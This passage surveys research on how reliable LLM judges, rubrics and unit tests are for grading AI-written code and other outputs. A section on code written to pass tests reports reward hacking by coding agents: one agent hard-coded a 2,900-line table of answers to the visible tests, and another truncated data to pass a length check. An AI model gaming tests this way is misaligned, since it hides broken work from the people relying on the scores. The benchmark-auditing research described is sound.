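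The range of a numeric rubric may also affect its reliability. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this form of the ICC falls if one grader consistently scores higher than another.

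| Items | 0-5 | 0-10 | 0-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six sets of items. But its lead over 0-100 is small, each set has only 25 items, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. The evidence against 0-10 is somewhat stronger, since it came last on five of the six sets. It came first on MT-Bench, the set closest to ordinary chatbot evaluation.

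The overall figures also overstate how reliable LLM graders are. They compare the average of 12 people with the average of six models, while single models reached an ICC of only 0.60 to 0.82 on the 0-5 scale. They combine tasks with different typical scores, which can raise the ICC much as pooling criteria raises kappa. Agreement was far lower on summaries and chatbot answers.

Graders could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than the number of available grades. It didn't test whether a yes/no verdict would work better. The results do show that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. When the same LLM scored MT-Bench answers on all three scales and Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range, the average intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.74.

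### The wording of a criterion

Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples in brackets to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant policy or study, raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points. Having an LLM expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points.

The second effect is large, but it may come from changed criteria rather than less careful grading. The people probably graded only against the original criteria, while the LLMs used the reworded ones. On the median function, "handles an empty list" might become "handles an empty list by returning a default value". Output B, which raises a clear error, meets the first version but not the second. An LLM could apply the new wording correctly and still disagree with a person who used the old one. Either way, a team that lets an LLM reword its rubric should have people check the new version before relying on old human labels.

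General instructions about strictness can also affect graders' scores. RuVerBench tested a prompt that told graders to accept a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models in this test. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark. If unmet criteria were as common in that sample as in the whole set, the sample contained about 29 of them for coding, and changing the verdict on one would move a score by nearly 2 points.

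LLMs cannot reliably score a criterion that has no definite answer, whatever the prompt. RuVerBench excludes about 6% of its source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information when the task sets no date. Its scores therefore measure how well LLMs apply fairly clear criteria, and accuracy on an unfiltered rubric would probably be lower.

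### Reference answers and smaller graders

A cheap model might grade as well as an expensive one if the rubric is good enough. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The main graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded six sets of model-written answers, a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers.

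Differences between the answers being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the grader models explained 0.2%. Raising a grader's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by at most 0.6% of full marks. The two cheapest graders agreed with each other more closely (intraclass correlation of 0.913) than two much more expensive ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort (0.813).

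To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed parts of it for 12 of the questions:

| What the graders received | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and scoring levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, graders' scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks, and scores from graders at low reasoning effort changed the most. Graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics problem, which they could solve themselves, but not on questions where they needed the official answer to check a response.

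The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, because the criteria made no measurable difference once the graders had the answer. Lin didn't test the criteria without the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help on their own. In many rubrics, though, the criteria contain the answer. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, required each criterion to include all the information a grader needs.

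The LLM graders in Lin's study gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers an average of 0.990, so they got both ends of the scale right. They also agreed with one another on the answers in between, but the study had no human graders, so it doesn't show whether a human examiner would have given the same marks.

RuVerBench's results suggest that the finding doesn't extend to long agent outputs. Lin's answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the relevant passage was easy to find. In RuVerBench, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored only 3.3 points below GPT-5.4 on research reports, but 17.8 points below it on coding sessions, which were about seven times as long. Even with a criterion, a grader has to find the evidence and follow how the session unfolded. Length may not be the only cause, since the coding criteria also covered different subjects. Some models are too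 weak to grade even the reports reliably, as Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance on them.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric on school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. A dash means the team didn't use the method on that task.

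| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: one call with the original rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting: an LLM first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items: a separate yes/no call for each item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition: an LLM splits the rubric into weighted parts | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
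| Prompt optimisation: software tunes the prompt on synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across five grader models and four tasks, the single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 cases, which supports the recommendation to start with the simplest method. The study's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing GPT-4.1 and similar models with weaker graders that used the same single-rubric method. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model and doesn't support the recommendation. The team didn't test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant.

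Some of the complex methods may also have failed for technical reasons. On the DNA task, four of the five models had the same error, 0.188, after prompt optimisation. Models judging the records independently would be unlikely to have identical errors, so the optimised prompt may have led all four to give nearly every record the same score. Metaprompting shows a similar pattern on harmful requests, where four models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437.

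The poor result for criteria decomposition doesn't count against rubrics like those in PRBench, in which experts write each criterion. Dev and colleagues had an LLM split an existing rubric into parts and then tried to reproduce the experts' overall score from them. That could fail even if the grader judges every part correctly, because an expert's overall impression may not equal any weighted sum of the parts.

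The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges should check criteria one at a time. In the RAND study, using a separate call for each criterion helped the weaker models on biology questions, where rubrics had up to 22 items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly. On the long DNA records, separate calls made all five models worse. In RuVerBench, by contrast, all six models tested became less accurate on long coding sessions when they had to check four or five criteria in one call, often by more than 10 points. Combining criteria made little difference on research reports. The RAND models were older and were predicting an overall score, so the RuVerBench result is the better guide for current graders that check separate criteria in long coding sessions.

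## How far can unit tests be trusted as the reference?

Unit tests nearly always give the same result when rerun, which makes them attractive reference labels for checking LLM graders. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran the tests on 1,929 archived solutions six times each, and the results varied for only two. But audits of coding benchmarks have found many tests that pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

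### Too weak and too strict

Tests pass bad code if they don't try the inputs on which it breaks. They fail good code if they require something the prompt never asked for. Both faults can occur in the same set of tests. The prompt for the median function asked only for the median of a list of numbers, and someone might test it like this:

```python
def test_odd_length():
    assert median([1, 3, 5]) == 3

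def test_empty_list():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        median([])
```

Output B, which is wrong only for lists of even length, passes both tests. Output A is correct, but it fails the second test because it raises an IndexError on an empty list, a case the prompt didn't mention.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems, for obvious faults before using it to assess LLM graders. Each problem comes with a reference solution that should pass the problem's tests, but the reference solutions for 20 Java and 39 Python problems failed. An empty function passed the tests for 9 Java problems, and a dummy function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or null, passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem.

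The team dropped all 86 of these problems, 19% of the benchmark. The 59 failures of reference solutions don't prove that the tests were too strict, since a missing package could have the same effect. The other 27 problems clearly had weak tests, because those tests accepted an empty function. Tests that reject an empty function may still accept one with a subtle bug. Crupi and colleagues later found a few such cases by hand. An LLM grader had correctly judged the code wrong, but the study had counted this as an error because the code passed the tests.

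### How much bad code passes?

Researchers usually look for weak tests by writing extra tests and running them on solutions that have already passed. For SWE-bench Verified, their estimates of the share of passing solutions that are wrong range from about 8% to 20%.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 passing patches (proposed changes to existing code). When the auditors ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, 68 patches (8%) failed, which is one of the lower figures.

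*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write harder tests, including some to catch plausible but wrong patches that GPT-5 had also written. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value to text.

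It is debatable whether those 25 patches are wrong. The task description, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so the new test could be filling a gap or adding a requirement. Yu and colleagues had this problem on a larger scale. They inspected their tests by hand and had to rewrite those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied too closely to the reference solution. Leaving these tasks out lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%.

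In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to write new tests without adding requirements. An LLM agent splits the prompt into requirements, looks for any that a passing solution seems to violate, and writes a test for each apparent violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the solution under review fails it. A second LLM agent then discards tests of anything the prompt doesn't require.

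| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is close to the 8% from the developers' own tests. This suggests that 20% is too high, although the audits covered different patches. Yao and colleagues also applied the *SWE-ABS* method to three of the other benchmarks, and in their own audit they confirmed only half of its rejections. The high figure for DeepSWE is more surprising, because its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects.

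These percentages still depend on an LLM's reading of the prompt. A lighter version of the method runs each new test on all the other solutions to the same task. On three benchmarks, it rejected 64% of passing solutions, while the full audit rejected 43%. The full audit confirmed fewer than half of the lighter version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to vague prompts. Human reviewers find these cases hard too. The audit of 877 patches also looked for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, and reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

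Some tests are much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 passing patches for programming-contest problems by submitting them to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for such problems. The judge rejected four (1.85%). Contest organisers write tests to catch wrong solutions, and contest problems usually state their inputs and outputs exactly, so there is less doubt about what the code should do.

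### Tests that reject good code

The largest audits of over-strict tests come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

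| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another task came from a code change that fixed three separate problems, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

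The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, and over-strict tests should be most common among those. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may include more.

Over-strict tests can also favor models that remember a project's code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass on such a task is evidence that the model has seen the project's later code, and may not show much about its programming ability.

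OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

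The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents named in 4.1%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 29.2% of passing solutions that Yao and colleagues rejected on this benchmark, because one weak test can let many bad solutions pass.

Fixing flawed tasks can change scores a lot without changing the order of the models much. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line work. After the fixes, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a correlation of 0.958. The harder tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.82 across 30 leading systems, many of which had very similar scores.

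### Unstable tests and changing environments

*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) defines a test as unstable, or "flaky", if it both passes and fails when run several times on the same code under the same conditions. Reruns by Ding and colleagues suggest that this is a small problem on SWE-bench Verified. They ran the tests three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core, and found two unstable results, both from the same task.

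Changes in the test setup caused more trouble. For 23 of the 1,929 solutions (1.2%), all six reruns contradicted the archived verdict. Seven of these contradictions followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that load a web page, which the reruns couldn't reach because they had no internet access. The cause of the remaining seven is unknown, and they didn't recur on another machine.

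Unit tests can also fail correct code when they run in a restricted environment. Some graders work offline and provide only the software packages that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues tried such a setup on 15 patches that had already passed. It rejected six, all of which passed again once the packages they needed were available. The team had picked tasks where it expected this problem, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in general.

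Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a larger effect. Changing the computing resources from the smallest setup to the largest shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points. However, the agents also work in the environment where the tests run, so the shift doesn't come from grading alone.

### Code written to pass the tests

Weak tests are more misleading when a model can see them and work towards passing them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the results. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the agent already knows it has to provide.

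In the most blatant case, an agent that had to build a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score. Yao and colleagues found a smaller trick on DeepSWE, in a task that called for compressed data, where a test compared only the data's length with a baseline. The model's code passed by cutting the data short, which corrupted it.

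Deliberate tricks like these were rare in *SpecBench*, although *EvilGenie* (2025) found some from all three commercial agents it tested, mostly on ambiguous problems. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking". That label seems too broad for a database that is merely unfinished, but either way the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

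Adding visible tests doesn't always narrow the gap. Tests that combine features cut it from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### What maintainers would merge

Code can also pass good tests and be unacceptable to its maintainers. To measure this, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three Python projects from SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. The study was published in March 2026. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

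Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points without it.

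The gap is real, but its size is much less certain because the correction is uncertain. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error margins leave out. The two published gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an uncorrected merge rate of about 23%. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 55%, the corrected gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30.

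The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are evidence that the tests passed patches they should have failed. Unit tests check whether code works, so rejecting a working patch for poor quality doesn't mean the tests were wrong. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

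METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Test scores were still about 24 points higher, this time with no correction for the human baseline, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the whole gap.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and all five models are now old.

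METR found little sign of over-strict tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% comes from a very different sample, which included only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's patches weren't a random sample, and many probably failed because they were wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so over-strict tests should cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

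### How test errors affect kappa

If the tests are sometimes wrong, even a perfect judge will disagree with them. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct, and the tests give the wrong verdict on 5 correct outputs and 5 incorrect ones. A perfect judge agrees with the tests on the other 90. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now take a judge that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of the tests. It agrees with them when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so observed agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.64. In general, for balanced outcomes and independent errors,

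**κ = (2a − 1)(2t − 1)**

where a is the judge's accuracy and t is the accuracy of the tests. Someone who knows t can divide the measured kappa by 2t − 1 to find what it would be against perfect labels. Here that gives 0.64/0.80 = 0.80.

The correction fails if the judge and the tests tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of shared errors while the judge's accuracy stays at 90%.

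| Judge's accuracy | Errors shared with the tests | Agreement with the tests | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1 (independent errors) | 82% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

A judge that shares half its errors with the tests agrees with them as often as a perfect judge does, and a judge that shares all its errors agrees with them more often. Shared errors are likely in practice, because a judge can easily overlook the same unusual case that the test writer forgot. On the median function, a judge that never considers even-length lists would mark output B as correct, and B also passes `test_odd_length`.

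Real test errors are rarely split so evenly. The audit by Yao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect on actual benchmarks. If all its rejections are correct and the tests make no other errors, a perfect grader would have a kappa with the tests of about 0.83 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.58 on DeepSWE. On those assumptions, an LLM grader with a kappa of 0.90 on DeepSWE would have to repeat many of the tests' mistakes.

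## Do LLM judges and rubrics agree with unit tests on the same code?

Agreement depends mostly on the kind of code being judged. On short, self-contained functions, the LLM judges of late 2026 agree with correct labels almost perfectly. On contest problems, agreement with tests ranges from weak to strong depending on the model. On changes to large projects, rubrics written with access to the project's code predict test results better than direct LLM judgements. No published study appears to compare rubrics, pairwise judges and tests on the same outputs.

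### Judging code without running it

After removing the faulty problems from CoderEval, Crupi and colleagues had eight LLMs each judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. Human developers wrote some of the functions and the same eight LLMs wrote the rest. Each judge saw a function with its description and signature and decided whether the function was correct, and GPT-4-turbo did this best.

| GPT-4-turbo | Java | Python |
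|---|---|---|
| Accepts functions that pass the tests | 72% | 46% |
| Accepts functions that fail the tests | 50% | 35% |
| Kappa with the tests | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The LLM judge accepted half of the wrong Java functions. It was stricter on Python but rejected more than half of the correct functions. With the same prompt, no other model had a kappa above 0.16 on Java or 0.09 on Python.

GPT-4-turbo also judged human-written code more harshly than LLM-written code. All the human-written Java functions passed their tests, but it rejected 47% of them. It accepted more of the LLM-written functions than passed. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to an LLM, but they didn't test this.

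The team read a sample of each model's errors to find their causes. When judges accepted wrong code, they had missed a bug in 37% of cases, lacked information about the surrounding project in 32%, and been given an ambiguous description in 27%. When judges rejected correct code, the most common cause (33%) was hallucination, such as criticising a statement that wasn't in the function.

Bugs that a tool inserts seem much easier to spot. After a tool put one bug into each of 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted, the model rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But it also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after an edit that didn't change what they did, such as renaming a variable.

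### Newer judges

Those eight models are long out of date. A follow-up, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), tested GPT-4.1-mini on Java functions and found a kappa of 0.54 with the tests. The model accepted 84% of the correct functions and rejected 77% of the wrong ones. Four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, reached kappas of 0.45 to 0.57 after training on examples of correct and incorrect code.

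Better judges account for only part of the rise from 0.21 to 0.54. About three quarters of the follow-up's problems came from Java versions of HumanEval and a similar set of simple exercises, which need less knowledge of a surrounding project than CoderEval's functions do. The code also came entirely from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

Contest problems are harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) collected 517 programs that 15 people using AI tools submitted for 13 new problems. The contest's system accepted 158. Four LLMs read each program with the problem statement and, where available, the participant's earlier exchanges with AI tools, then estimated the probability that the system had accepted it.

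| Judge | ROC-AUC | Matthews coefficient | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.924 | 0.782 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.821 | 0.440 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.769 | 0.498 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.212 | 2.7 |

Kappa can be no higher than the Matthews coefficient here. DeepSeek's lead is well outside the margin of error. Judging by the times, which come from runs without the participants' exchanges, DeepSeek probably reasoned at length before answering, while GPT-5.2 and Claude answered almost at once. That difference may explain the lead, so the table is weak evidence of how these models would rank if all of them had time to reason.

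Judges had to estimate running time from the code as well as spot wrong answers, because 147 of the 359 rejected programs (41%) ran too slowly.

Each judge also scored the programs from 1 to 5 on two rubric criteria, the suitability of the algorithm and robustness. The average of these scores predicted acceptance slightly better than the probability did for DeepSeek (by 0.04 in ROC-AUC) and slightly worse for GPT-5.2 (by 0.03), with no detectable difference for the other two judges. Giving the judges more information had a much larger effect. ROC-AUC was 0.13 to 0.30 higher when they had the full problem statement and more relevant context than in an earlier run, when they had only the problem's identifier.

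### Checking code against a written specification

A judge's strictness can change with the prompt. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) asked three models whether correct programs met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. The table shows how many of the correct HumanEval programs each model accepted.

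| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

Jin and Chen's explanation is that asking a model for a fix leads it to assume something needs fixing. A judge asked to fix the median function might reject output A for crashing on an empty list, even though the prompt never mentioned empty lists. The effect was large only for GPT-4o.

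Every program was correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. This limit also applies to Jin and Chen's remedy, a prompt that has the model describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. The remedy raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate to 85.4%, but it may only have made the model more lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), an extended version of the study, added buggy programs. When a longer prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy programs on HumanEval, so that prompt had made it much stricter in general.

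*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the extended study in November with the original programs, labels and scoring, but with six current models as judges, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked to explain and fix, the new judges rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs, compared with 60.7% in the original results.

Much of the remaining 20.3% came from wrong labels. One part of the benchmark had 533 items but only 91 different requirements, so a single wrong label could count against a judge several times. After an audit had removed many doubtful programs, Farrag found inputs that exposed defects in another 79. The results with corrected labels are below, with kappas calculated from the error rates.

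| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Accepts buggy programs | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Kappa if half the programs are buggy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Kappa if a tenth are buggy | 0.83 | 0.76 |

These figures probably overstate the judges' performance slightly. Farrag searched for defects only in programs that a judge had rejected, so a program whose defect every judge missed would still count as correct. The buggy programs also contained planted bugs, which were already easy for GPT-4-turbo to detect in 2025. The tasks are short, public and years old, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. Still, an old judge's low kappa on this kind of code does not indicate what current judges can do.

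### Tests, a judge and people on the same research code

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, graded the same code in three ways. They removed a function from the published code of 23 research papers on language models, giving 28 tasks, and had six AI systems rewrite the missing functions. About three unit tests per task checked each result. An LLM judge and human annotators classified it as completely correct, correct in its logic but badly implemented, or wrong in its logic. Converted from percentages, the numbers of functions that each method accepted as fully correct are:

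| System | Tests | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 as an agent | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini as an agent | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| **Total of 168** | **61** | **31** | **52** |

Yan and colleagues describe pass rates as accuracy, highest for the tests and lowest for the LLM judge, but pass rates show only which method was more lenient. The paper doesn't report how often the tests and the judge agreed on individual functions, though the totals limit how high that agreement could be. Even if all 31 functions that the judge accepted had passed the tests, the two would have disagreed on 30 of 168, and kappa would be 0.57. By the same calculation, kappa between the tests and the people could be as high as 0.85.

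The judge and the people chose the same category 62.5% of the time, although the paper later gives the figure as more than 70%. In nearly all the disagreements, a person accepted code that the judge rejected. The judge's prompt included the original function, and Yan and colleagues think the judge penalised working solutions that looked different from it. That would partly explain why the judge rejected some code that passed the tests, though three tests per task will also miss some bugs.

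### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of pairwise judges with tests. It has 5,352 pairs based on contest problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. In 2,103 of them, the judge chooses between a program that passed all its tests and one that failed at least one. The rest concern repairs to faulty code and the expected results of tests. Judges saw every pair in both orders and couldn't declare a tie.

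Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, picking the passing program 82.0% of the time. The passing program came first and second equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length before answering, picked it 58.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.17. Qwen3-8B, a small model that does reason, reached 71.2%. For some judges, accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first.

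Stronger models wrote these programs, so the bugs are subtler and the pairs are harder to judge than those in JudgeBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always right. But like JudgeBench, the set includes only pairs in which one program passes and the other fails. The judges are also more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the models score each program on its own, from 1 to 5. The table shows four of these models. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right, wrong and tied results.

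| Judge | Direct comparison | Tied scores | Separate scores, ties excluded | Separate scores, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 75.5% | 46.6% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.6% | 49.2% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 51.6% | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 65.3% | 56.3% | 62.0% | 55.2% |

Direct comparison does better once ties are counted, as Landesberg found with GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that direct comparison suits code better, and they are right when the task is to pick the better of two programs.

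Judges were less accurate on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro than on those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting affects the verdicts. A simpler explanation is difficulty, because the problems a stronger model solves only some of the time are harder. Removing comments from the code lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average, which suggests that the judges relied mainly on the code itself.

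### Rubrics written from the project's code

Raghavendra and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of rubrics with tests. For each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project, searching and opening files over up to 30 turns, and then wrote a rubric for judging fixes. It could read the project's existing tests but not the hidden ones that decide whether a fix passes. Its rubrics had more than 20 criteria on average, in four groups:

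- **File change:** the fix edits the right places and nothing else.
- **Specification:** it does what the problem description asks.
- **Integrity:** it doesn't weaken tests or make unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave correctly when it runs.

Access to the project makes the criteria more specific. For one problem, a rubric written from the description alone required a change to the file that handles keyboard markup, while the rubric written with access to the project required a change to the `KeyboardTransform` class.

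Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder, then each wrote 16 patches per problem. GPT-5 marked every criterion as met or not met without running the code. Measured against the hidden tests, the scores for Qwen3-32B's patches had the ROC-AUC of 0.886 given earlier. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while the scores of failing patches varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5. Failing patches lost points in every group of criteria except integrity, since a patch can leave the rest of a project intact without fixing the bug.

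GPT-5's grading was stable. When it graded 100 criteria five times each, its verdict varied on only 2% of the criteria by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those by Qwen3-32B.

### Picking one patch out of 16

To compare the rubrics with other methods, Raghavendra and colleagues had each method choose one of the 16 patches for every problem, then counted how many chosen patches passed the hidden tests.

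| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Direct correctness score from an LLM | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
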